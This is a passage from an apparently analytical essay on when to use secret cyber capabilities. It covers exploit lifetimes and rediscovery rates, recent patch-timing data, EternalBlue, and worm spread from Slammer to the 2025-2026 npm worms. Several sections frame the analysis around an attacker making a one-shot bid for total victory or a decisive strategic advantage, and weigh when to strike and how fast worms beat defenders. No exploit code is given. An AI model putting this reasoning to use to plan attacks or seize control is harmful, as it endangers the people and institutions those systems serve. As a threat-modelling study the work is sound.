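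The model also covers only one resource at a time. An owner who can replace a lost exploit risks less by using it. If the owner of the permanent secret in the table has an even chance of finding an equally good one within a year of using it, the same formula gives a best threshold of 16 instead of 32. A tool that needs several flaws at once is less likely to last than any one of them. If it relies on four, as Stuxnet did, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, the tool has a 66 per cent chance.

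The fourth simplification, that the opponent cannot retaliate, is probably the most serious. Britain delayed Window mainly because it feared that Germany would drop foil over British cities, and the formula has no term for that risk. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) includes a simulated contest between a government and a hacker, with settings based on the real exploit EternalBlue. The government does better not to attack when the hacker probably lacks a working exploit, because an attack may reveal the method and the hacker may then use it against the government, which has many more vulnerable machines than the hacker does.

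Fear of the opponent can also lead an owner to attack sooner. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how two rational sides might each become more likely to strike because each worries that the other's fear will lead it to strike first. An owner who expects to be hit first has less reason to save a capability for later.

*CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for cyber conflict, models a defender who learns about new attacks. The defender starts with a list of known attacks that excludes the attacker's zero-days, and adds each zero-day after discovering and analysing it. This makes the defender harder to surprise as the contest goes on, whereas Axelrod and Iliev keep stealth and persistence fixed.

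The formula also leaves out the choice that Green and Long studied, revealing a secret for political gain. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen argues that a state might do this during a crisis to substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Axelrod makes a related point about peacetime in his notes. If a secret loses value every year and important events are rare, much of its value will be gone before the next event, so the owner has a reason to use it now to influence what the rival builds.

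### The cost of getting caught

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out losses. Their example is the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which harmed relations with Germany when it came to light. They also call the idea of stakes too vague to use, because in a tense political climate every situation seems to have high stakes. They warn that a model that omits losses may encourage governments to use cyberweapons "early and often".

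Axelrod and Iliev say that side effects belong in the estimate of the gain, but their formula has no separate term for losses from discovery. If such a loss takes 5 from the owner's payoff at every use of the perishable secret in the table, the best threshold rises from 8 to 16.

Paulson and Griffin go further and replace the threshold with a date. They drop the stakes and give the weapon a gain, *G(t)*, and a loss, *L(t)*, that may change over time. The value of deploying it at time τ is:

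V(τ) = (Pw)^τ × G(τ) + the sum, over all later times t, of w^t × [E[G(t)] × S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] × (1 − S^(t−τ))]

Here *E* is the expected value. The first term is the immediate gain, reduced by the chance that the weapon expires before its owner deploys it. The rest of the formula counts a gain for each period the weapon stays hidden and a loss for each period after its discovery. As printed, the formula applies *P* only to the immediate gain, so a weapon that expires before deployment still contributes later gains and losses. This makes the formula's results for late deployment hard to trust.

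If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the model implies that the weapon should be used now or never, because no better occasion is coming. Axelrod and Iliev had already concluded that it should be used immediately when stakes are constant. Including losses adds the possibility that it should never be used. For a weapon that works once, with *w* = 0.9 and a constant yearly loss starting the following year, the future losses add up to nine times one year's loss, and the immediate gain must exceed that total. This test is strict because it assumes a constant loss, while diplomatic anger usually fades.

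Paulson and Griffin also let the gain rise or fall at random by a fixed step each period. They simulated 10,000 such paths, each ten steps long, and recorded which deployment date had the highest value. The best date was usually the last when the steps were small, and about the second when they were ten times as large. But they picked each date after seeing the whole path, so the result doesn't show when an attacker, who can't see the future, should act.

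Paulson and Griffin then re-examined Axelrod and Iliev's cases and agreed that China had acted too early over rare earths. For Aramco, an immediate attack is the better choice in their constant model only if the gain is above 11.3, compared with a yearly loss of 2. They infer that Iran must have expected a very large gain or, from their random model, that it was very unsure of future gains. Like Axelrod and Iliev, they explain the attack with a value inferred from the attack itself. Their criticism that Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out losses is stronger than the case for their own model, which requires forecasting gains and losses that are no easier to measure than stakes.

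### A bid for total victory

These models suit an owner who can try again after failing. They fit less well when an attacker seeks a decisive strategic advantage, because success ends the contest and the attacker may be destroyed if the attempt fails. If either happens, the attacker has no further use for the weapon, so the chance that it survives being used hardly matters.

The stakes are also nearly constant, since world domination is worth about as much next year as this year. Axelrod and Iliev recommend immediate use when stakes are constant. But their formula assumes that an owner who uses the capability will get the gain. A bid for total victory may fail, and its chances may improve with preparation, so the attacker has to judge when those chances will be best.

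Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the chance of success is 50 per cent now and 60 per cent next year. With *w* = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × *P* × 0.6, which exceeds 0.5 only if the secret has at least a 93 per cent chance of surviving the year. If the chance is lower, the attacker does better to strike now.

This calculation assumes that an attacker who never strikes gets nothing. Axelrod notes that his strategy maximises average winnings and ignores both risk aversion and the possibility of running out of money while waiting. In a bid for total victory, those omissions can reverse the answer. An attacker whose ordinary life is worth 0.7 on the same scale should refuse both the 50 and the 60 per cent chance, while a government that expects to fall within the year may accept much worse odds.

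## How long does a software flaw stay useful, before and after a patch?

Whether to save a secret for another year depends on its chance of surviving that year. Researchers have come closest to measuring this chance in software, because companies keep dated records of the flaws they fix. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a flaw's life as a series of dates. A programmer introduces the flaw by mistake, and an attacker finds it and starts using it. The software's maker learns of it, the public hears about it, and the maker releases a patch. The owners of the affected machines then install the patch, some within hours and some never, and the flaw remains a threat until the last of them has done so.

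The events don't always come in this order. The maker may find the flaw before any attacker does, and some attackers start only after they learn of the flaw from an announcement. An *n-day* is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch available, that remains open on some machines. Many attacks use n-days, so a flaw can still be valuable to attackers long after it becomes public.

### Years in secret

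Secret exploits are hard to study because their owners don't publish them. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits from a private group that developed them. They called the group BUSBY to keep it anonymous. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and the records left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

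The table shows what had become of the flaws behind these exploits by March 2016.

| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| The public still did not know of it, and the maker still maintained the software | 66 |
| The public still did not know of it, and the maker had stopped maintaining the software, so no patch would come | 13 |
| An outsider found it, and a patch or security notice followed | 69 |
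| An outsider described it in public without a security notice, sometimes unaware that it was a security flaw | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed it | 8 |
| Programmers removed it by chance while rewriting the code, though older versions still had it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits stay secret from 127 that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret in maintained software or exposed by outsiders. Averaging only the exposed exploits would have left out the longest lifetimes, so they used methods from medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. They estimated that a quarter of exploits are exposed within 18 months of discovery and half within about five years, while a quarter are still secret after nine and a half years. The average lifetime was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. Because many of the exploits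 were still secret, this average assumes that the risk of exposure stays the same from year to year.

Ablon and Bogart found that none of the features they tested predicted how long an exploit would last. They looked at the type of flaw, the operating system, the kind of exploit, and whether the software was open source, but with only 127 exploits they could have missed real differences. The wide spread of lifetimes still supports Smeets's comparison of an exploit to salmon with no best-before date. An owner who knows that the average is 6.9 years can't tell whether a particular exploit will last one year or ten.

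These lifetimes are measured from the discovery of a flaw, whether or not anyone later used it in an attack. One group of developers told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits went unused. The study therefore provides evidence mainly about persistence, and much less about stealth.

BUSBY's own records show that outsiders exposed 75 flaws, while rewriting the code removed only 21. Contrary to those records, the developers and other specialists whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that most exploits stopped being useful because programmers changed the code, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. None of them believed that a customer's attack had exposed an exploit, but this is weak evidence because developers rarely learn what customers do with an exploit and could easily miss one lost this way.

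"Alive" also meant only that the public didn't know about the flaw. An exploit would still have counted as alive if a second government had found the flaw and kept quiet, even though BUSBY's customers would no longer have had it to themselves.

### Two estimates of rediscovery

The chance that somebody else finds the same flaw matters to governments as well as attackers, because a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens' computers open to attack. Keeping it secret is less dangerous if rivals and criminals are unlikely to find it.

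Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.76 per cent of a stockpile of exploits in a typical year, and less than 1 per cent in a typical 90 days. Over the 14 years, the public learned of about 40 per cent, including the eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four products and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with rates of 10.8 per cent for the browser Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android phones. The rate for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, was only 3.5 per cent, but that is based on two rediscoveries among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

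Herr and Schneier (2017) revised these figures in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledging two mistakes in a version they had published shortly before, in July 2017. They had counted many duplicate reports that Google's own testing system had generated automatically, and they had gone too far in applying their rates to the National Security Agency's (NSA) secret stock of flaws. After checking the Chrome records by hand and filtering the Firefox ones, they lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points and dropped the claim about the NSA.

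Much of the remaining gap arises because the two studies examined different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues began with flaws that somebody had reported to the software's maker. Many people search popular browsers with similar automated tools, so they often find the same ones. A flaw that only an intelligence service has found never appears among these reports. BUSBY's specialists were looking for flaws that governments could use, and probably searched in places and with methods that most outsiders did not. Herr and colleagues also counted every case in which any two parties found the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart counted only cases in which someone publicly disclosed a flaw that one private group already knew about.

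Herr and colleagues accept that these differences matter, but they still think the RAND rate is too low. They object that the RAND data set is small, and that nobody can check it because it is secret. Their own method misses rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and because software makers don't always record a second report. In 2014, for example, two teams found the OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed within days of each other, and OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

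Part of the gap lies within the RAND study. If exploits live 6.9 years on average and the risk of death is constant, about 13.5 per cent should die each year, more than twice the 5.76 per cent in the same study. The lower figure comes from a larger group that includes exploits whose flaws had disappeared when the code was rewritten or whose status was uncertain. It is also the median of the yearly rates, so a few years with many deaths hardly affect it. BUSBY's records are therefore compatible with an annual loss of 6 to about 13 per cent. The upper end is close to the overall rate Herr and colleagues found, but this is partly a coincidence, since they could count rediscoveries only until a patch came out.

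In the previous section's model, the difference matters little to the owner of an exploit that works only once, with stakes from 1 to 32. The owner does best to act when the stakes reach 16, whether the unused exploit has a 94 or an 87 per cent chance of lasting the year, and the exploit is worth about 18 in the first case and 17 in the second. The difference matters more to an attacker planning a single bid for total victory, who should wait only if the secret has at least a 93 per cent chance of surviving the year. This attacker should therefore wait at the lower RAND loss rate but strike now at the higher one.

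Both studies also predate the use of AI to search for flaws, so the yearly loss may be higher now.

### From a few victims to many

Measuring how long an exploit lasts once someone attacks with it requires a different kind of record. Bilge and Dumitras used data from 11 million Windows computers, shared with consent by customers of the American security company Symantec. They started with publicly known flaws and identified malicious files that exploited them. Then they searched old download records for each file's earliest appearance. If a file appeared before the public learned of the flaw, they had found a zero-day attack.

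They found 18 zero-days that attackers had used between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the public learned of the flaw, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. The true average was probably longer, because the records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier.

These attackers kept using their exploits after the first attack, in most cases for months. They usually chose few targets, which probably helped them stay hidden. Fifteen of the 18 exploits reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The other three reached thousands or millions of users. One of them helped spread Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that infected about 370,000 computers and went undetected for more than two months.

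The average of 312 days is much shorter than RAND's 6.9 years, but Ablon and Bogart counted from the day a developer found the flaw, while Bilge and Dumitras counted from the first sign of an attack. If the risk of exposure is constant, an average of 312 days gives an exploit in use about a 31 per cent chance of lasting a year, compared with 87 to 94 per cent for BUSBY's exploits. This fits the assumption that attacking with an exploit shortens its life. But the real difference is probably smaller, because Symantec's records can include only attacks that someone eventually caught. They would omit an exploit that an intelligence service used unnoticed for ten years, which would make the calculated average too low.

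For the 18 zero-days, Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after the public learned of the flaw. That is the largest increase, and some of it may reflect better detection, since antivirus companies now knew what to look for. Bilge and Dumitras think the main cause was other attackers reusing an exploit that was known to work. Criminals seem to watch announcements closely, since 42 per cent of the flaws that were disclosed in those years and went on to be exploited came under attack within 30 days.

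Disclosure can therefore end one attacker's advantage while giving many others a weaker version of it. A spy who relied on the flaw to enter a few careful organisations needs another way in once they patch, but criminals who had never heard of the flaw can now try it on anyone who hasn't patched.

### Attacks and repairs in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have since become faster. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, investigates break-ins and estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Its estimate for 2018 was 63 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average at minus seven days, based on investigations in 2025, which means the first known attack came a week before the patch on average.

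Kutscher concludes that attackers now "routinely" start before the patch. The average alone cannot show this, because a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones. If attackers exploited one flaw 78 days before its patch and three others 10, 20 and 20 days after theirs, the average would be minus seven days, even though they exploited three of the four only after the patch.

The security company VulnCheck instead keeps a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks, and compares the date of the earliest evidence with the date the flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited about 23 per cent of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known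 exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

Mandiant's average of minus seven days and VulnCheck's finding that more than three-quarters of the flaws came under attack only after publication can both be true, even of the same flaws, because Mandiant reports an average and VulnCheck a share and a median. Mandiant also counts from the day the patch is released, while VulnCheck counts from the day the flaw is published, which may come before or after the patch. Their samples differ too. Mandiant's comes from break-ins serious enough for the victim to call in investigators, and some of the intruders were spies who specialised in network equipment. A third of VulnCheck's flaws were in software for managing websites, much of it small add-ons for WordPress.

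In VulnCheck's figures, the share of flaws exploited by publication day fell, and the median time to exploitation also fell. These can both happen if attackers exploited fewer flaws before publication but exploited the rest sooner afterwards. Garrity counts about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45 per cent in six months, partly because of AI tools.

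The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, measures how quickly organisations patch their machines, which the other two companies' timing figures do not show. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws known to be under attack, and the median time to fix one was 43 days. For the 200 or so flaws that came under attack within a month, an organisation that takes 43 days will patch after attacks have begun. An office that has patched 99 of its 100 computers has not fully fixed a flaw, because an attacker can still use the remaining computer.

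All three sets of figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. They leave out the many flaws that nobody attacks, so they make the average flaw look more dangerous than it is. They also omit exploits that are still secret, which makes attackers look less successful than they are. The fall in Mandiant's figure from 63 days to minus seven may partly reflect investigators getting better at recognising zero-day attacks. The drop in VulnCheck's figure from 29 to 23 per cent may shrink as evidence of early attacks in 2026 comes to light.

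### EternalBlue

The EternalBlue exploit went through all of these stages, and their effects differed from victim to victim. The NSA developed it for a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had gained a great deal of intelligence from it. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, but they kept it secret.

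As far as is publicly known, the NSA lost EternalBlue through theft, not because a target noticed an attack. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the agency. The NSA then warned Microsoft, according to the *Post*, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, making it available to criminals when it was already an n-day with a month-old patch.

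The leak also gave outsiders rare evidence of how often others find the flaws a government keeps secret. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in it had already turned up in other people's attacks and been patched, a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent. They warn against relying on this figure because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the leak contained.

WannaCry, a worm that locked a computer's files and demanded payment, appeared on 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch. It used EternalBlue to spread to other machines, and within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted roughly a third of hospital trusts, and doctors had to cancel thousands of appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

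Installing the patch would have protected these hospitals. A British security researcher stopped the outbreak within hours by another means, registering a web address that the worm checked before it spread. After the damage had begun, Microsoft also released a public patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. Ablon and Bogart would have classed the XP flaw as one that could never be patched.

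After that, the flaw was widely known. Yet on 27 June, 105 days after the patch and more than six weeks after WannaCry, another worm, NotPetya, used EternalBlue and caused even greater damage. It began in Ukraine with a corrupted update to an accounting program and spread through the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The American government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

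Missing patches caused only part of this damage. NotPetya also used passwords it found on infected machines to spread from unpatched computers to patched ones on the same network. A company could therefore have updated nearly all its machines and still lost most of them. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If they were right, two states used the exploit to do enormous harm after a third state had lost it.

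In May 2019, more than two years after the patch, the security company ESET reported that it was still blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to use EternalBlue every day. Many of these attempts probably reached machines that were already safe, but attackers evidently still found enough vulnerable ones to keep trying.

### One careful target and a whole population

The idea that an exploit is used once and then gone is partly right for a single well-run organisation. If it installs patches within days, it closes the flaw soon after the maker fixes it, and an attacker who depended on that flaw has to find another. But until someone notices the attacks, even a careful organisation may be open to the same exploit for months. Closing the flaw also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher reports that some spies stayed inside network equipment for nearly 400 days, and that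 their access routinely survived the usual clean-up.

A flaw stays useful after a patch to a criminal who will take money from anyone, because some machines remain unpatched for years. Suppose that each organisation has a 95 per cent chance of having installed the patch, independently of the others. An attacker who tries ten organisations has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one unpatched, and an attacker who tries a hundred is almost certain to find one.

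A flaw that already has a patch is less useful to an attacker who has to get into every one of a particular set of targets. If only one organisation in ten had patched, a criminal willing to attack anyone would still have many victims, but the chance that all of a chosen hundred were still open would be about 1 in 38,000. An attacker who needs all of them therefore has good reason to attack before the patch exists, even though the flaw will go on harming other people for years.

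## How much can a fast computer worm do before anyone reacts?

An attacker who has to get into every target in a set can try to reach them all before any responds. If the attack spreads faster than defenders can react, countermeasures arrive too late and the third premise of the single-blow argument fails. The best evidence comes from self-copying worms such as WannaCry, which can spread without anyone opening a file or clicking a link.

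Early worms left people some time to act. At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, an American student, released the first worm to cause widespread damage. Six and a half hours later, as Moore, Shannon and Brown recount in *Code-Red* (2002), Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted, "There may be a virus loose on the Internet." By 2003, a worm could infect most of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

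### From one machine to thousands

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described a worm's growth with the logistic equation, which also describes how a disease spreads when everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else:

di/dt = Ki(1 − i)

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that each infected one finds per unit of time. Of *N* vulnerable machines, *Ni* are spreading the worm. Each finds *K* others, but a share *i* of those are already infected, so only *K*(1 − *i*) are new. The worm therefore infects *NKi*(1 − *i*) more machines per unit of time, and dividing by *N* gives the equation.

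While *i* is small, 1 − *i* is close to 1, and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals of 0.693/*K*. Later the worm mostly finds machines that it has already infected, so growth slows and stops. For an outbreak that starts from a single machine, the solution is:

i/(1 − i) = e^(Kt)/(N − 1)

In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). *K* is then 0.693/8.5, or 0.0815 per second, so each infected machine finds a new victim about every 12 seconds. The table uses the equation to calculate the spread from one infected machine among 75,000, roughly the number that Slammer is known to have reached.

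| Time since the first infection | Infected machines | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 130 | 0.2% |
| 1.5 minutes | 1,500 | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 | 19% |
| 2.5 minutes | 54,900 | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 | 97% |

A defence that blocked this worm everywhere after 90 seconds would save 98 per cent of the machines, while one that took three minutes would save 3 per cent. But hardly anyone could notice the worm in the first minute, because only about 130 machines in the world have it. With ten times as many vulnerable machines and the same *K*, the worm would need only 28 more seconds to reach any given share of them.

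The equation leaves out several things that slow a real worm. It assumes that *K* is the same for every machine and that nobody patches, disconnects or repairs any of them during the outbreak. It also assumes that the network can carry all the traffic.

### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch for it on 26 June 2001. The first version of the worm spread slowly because of a programming mistake. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

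Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to Code Red with a *K* of 1.8 per hour, and Moore and colleagues with 1.6. These values imply that the worm doubled about every 25 minutes, although a later paper on Slammer gives 37 minutes for Code Red. At either pace, people had time to clear the worm by restarting their machines, or to install the patch. But a restarted machine could catch the worm again, and many did while their owners were installing the patch.

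Code Red stopped mostly on its own, because its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC and start flooding a White House website with traffic, and by then it had found most of its targets. On 1 August it started spreading again, also as programmed, and infected about 275,000 machines in a day. Staniford and colleagues inferred from its slower growth that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. Moore and colleagues got more direct evidence by checking a daily sample of the machines infected in July, and found that only about 32 per cent had the patch when the worm returned, rising to 64 per cent afterwards. They cite an estimate that recovery cost $2.6 billion, including damage from a second worm that used the same flaw.

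Slammer was about a hundred times faster. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. That flaw also had a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. According to the equation, reaching 90 per cent would have taken less than three minutes. The real worm followed the curve closely at first, then slowed because its own traffic clogged the networks.

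Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone did considerable harm. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and so did the terminals that emergency call-takers used in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise and separate from legitimate traffic. The blocking relieved the networks but came too late to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The third premise was therefore false for Slammer.

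Witty, which appeared on 19 March 2004, had far fewer potential victims. It spread through a flaw in firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 machines. It reached most of the vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes. Unlike the other two worms, it was destructive, and overwrote random parts of the hard drive until the machine crashed.

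Within 12 hours, half of the machines infected with Witty had stopped spreading it. Shannon and Moore think this was mainly because the worm had crashed them, though owners and network operators helped by cleaning machines and blocking traffic. They also infer that the worm started from a prepared set of machines, because 110 were spreading it within the first ten seconds. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes that the machines were prepared, but not that the worm started suddenly.

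All three worms used n-days, so a patch could protect anyone who installed it in time. Owners had weeks or months to do so for Code Red and Slammer, but only about a day for Witty, whose victims cared enough about security to run a firewall. No machine would be patched against a worm that used a zero-day, so these outbreaks probably understate how many machines a well-prepared attacker could reach.

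### Half a second in a simulation

The year before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues argued that much faster worms were possible. They used the term *flash worm* for a hypothetical worm whose author already knows the address of every vulnerable machine, and estimated that it could infect nearly all of them in tens of seconds.

Staniford and three colleagues later shortened that estimate in a simulation based on Slammer. The simulated worm infected 95 per cent of a million machines in about half a second, according to *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006). The result assumes a complete list of targets, a first machine that can send 750 million bits a second, and fast connections on the other machines that help spread the worm. Under the same bandwidth assumptions, the worms in Nicol's own simulations spread two to five times faster.

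The security researcher Michal Zalewski had doubted even the estimate of 30 seconds. In a message that Staniford (2001) quotes in *Re: Flash Worms*, he guessed that overloaded links would slow such a worm, and that firewalls and the variety of systems on the internet would limit how many machines it could infect. Slammer's own traffic did slow it down, which supports his first guess, but this only stretched the outbreak to several minutes, still too fast for people to intervene.

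An attacker facing human defenders gains little by cutting a worm's spreading time from ten minutes to half a second, because network operators needed up to an hour to start blocking Slammer. The extra speed would matter against automatic defences, which Moore, Paxson and colleagues saw as the only kind that could limit a worm like Slammer.

### The worms on npm, 2025 and 2026

More recent worms have spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made pieces of software called packages. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' passwords and access keys and used them to publish infected versions of packages those developers maintained. Other developers who installed the infected versions could then have their own passwords and keys stolen.

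People had much more time to react to Shai-Hulud than to Slammer. Security companies published their first analyses on 15 September. The next day Krebs on Security (2025), a news site, counted at least 187 infected packages. A week later CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, put the number at more than 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The infected packages were removed from the registry, and npm tightened its publishing rules, according to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*.

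These countermeasures ended the outbreak, but the method still worked afterward. In February 2026 a similar worm turned up in at least 19 packages before npm and two other companies shut it down, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports. In March another worm reached nearly 50, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. The largest count came in August, for a worm called ChainDrop, though early counts of an outbreak are evidently rough. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports more than 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, reports about three times as many.

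Exposure also helped other attackers. A group called TeamPCP leaked Shai-Hulud's code in May 2026, and about a week later researchers found a nearly unchanged copy on npm. The copy had only 825 downloads when *Four Malicious npm Packages Deliver Infostealers and Phantom Bot DDoS Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) described it, so having the code did not give the copier the original's reach. In September, after a gap of 111 days, an already documented version of the worm appeared in four new releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this version got past npm's malware scanning.

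Burn-on-use is weak here because no single patch can fix the flaw these worms exploit. They rely on stolen access keys and on programmers' trust in packages published by others, so thousands of developers would have to change how they work. But npm, the central registry through which the worms spread, can delete an infected package for everyone at once, while Slammer's victims had no such central way to stop it.

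### Reached, vulnerable and out of action

The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline are the normal total for the packages ChainDrop infected, not a count of computers that caught the worm. Only people who installed an infected version were exposed. Similarly, the 90 per cent figure for Slammer is a share of vulnerable machines, not of all computers.

A faster worm can reach a larger share of the vulnerable machines, but its speed doesn't change how many machines run the flawed software without a patch. In 2003, Slammer infected roughly one in 57,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion or so addresses, many of which were unused. If 30 per cent of all computers have a flaw and a worm reaches 95 per cent of those, it hits 28.5 per cent of all computers, and even an infinitely fast worm would hit only 30 per cent.

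How long a worm's damage lasts is a separate question from how fast it spreads. Restarting a machine was enough to remove Code Red, while a victim of Witty might have to replace lost files. Slammer spread much faster than Witty but did less damage to the machines themselves.

### Eight and a half million machines at once

An accident in July 2024 showed all three quantities on a large scale. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then the update had hit 8.5 million devices. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, report Microsoft's estimate that these were under 1 per cent of all Windows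 machines.

The small percentage had large effects because many of Falcon's customers run critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*, 2024). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to look for failures at 2,232 American hospitals and detected them at 759, or 34 per cent. An attacker can therefore do harm far out of proportion to the share of machines affected if the vulnerable ones run critical services. The hospital scans detected lost connections but did not measure harm to patients. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 22 per cent dealt directly with patient care, and more than half either had nothing to do with it or could not be identified.

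Recovery took much longer than failure. The repair could not reach a crashed computer over the internet, so someone had to go to each machine. Tully and colleagues timed hospital outages by scanning network addresses, and found that 58 per cent ended within six hours and 8 per cent lasted more than two days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to more than 97 per cent of its normal level by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those figures include machines that never crashed, so the crashed machines must have recovered more slowly than the percentages suggest.

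Recovery from a deliberate attack would probably take longer. CrowdStrike knew what it had sent out, withdrew it and told customers how to repair their machines. The update also had not been written to destroy files. When a successful attack forces a hospital onto emergency procedures, it stays on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. An attack on thousands of organisations at once would also leave them competing for the same technicians.

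The accident also showed a risk of fast defence. CrowdStrike had designed this type of update to respond quickly to new threats, and the same speed that helps against a worm spread the fault to millions of machines. The company has since promised to send such updates to a few machines first and then to larger and larger groups. This should catch more mistakes, but during an outbreak it would also delay protection for the machines updated last.

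### What speed buys a one-shot attacker

A fast worm can let an attacker infect nearly every vulnerable computer before anyone can protect them. A warning from the first victim doesn't help the others, because they are already infected by the time that victim understands the attack.

However fast a worm spreads, it can't infect a machine that doesn't have the flaw it exploits. Mac and Linux computers kept working during the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, so a hospital that used several operating systems could keep some of its machines running. An attacker could prepare a separate exploit for each operating system, but all of them would have to stay secret until the day of the attack.

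Complete isolation also protects machines. Windows computers that were offline for those 78 minutes escaped the CrowdStrike update. A firewall alone is less reliable. Moore and colleagues found Code Red infections at 390 addresses belonging to private networks, and the Witty worm entered through the firewall itself.

Backups and manual operation limit how much the attacker gains from the machines that fail. A backup shortens the disruption only if the worm can't reach it. Manual operation keeps essential work going at a reduced rate, though Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for it and that it carries a higher risk of medical error. When WannaCry hit the English health service in 2017, infected hospitals admitted fewer patients and five of them diverted emergency cases. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found no reported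 increase in deaths, though it calls mortality a crude measure of harm.

A fast worm may be enough for an attacker who only wants to ground flights for a day. But to gain a decisive strategic advantage, an attacker has to turn hours or weeks of disruption into lasting control before the victims restore their machines, while also facing everyone whose machines kept working.

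## How does one victim's discovery protect the others?

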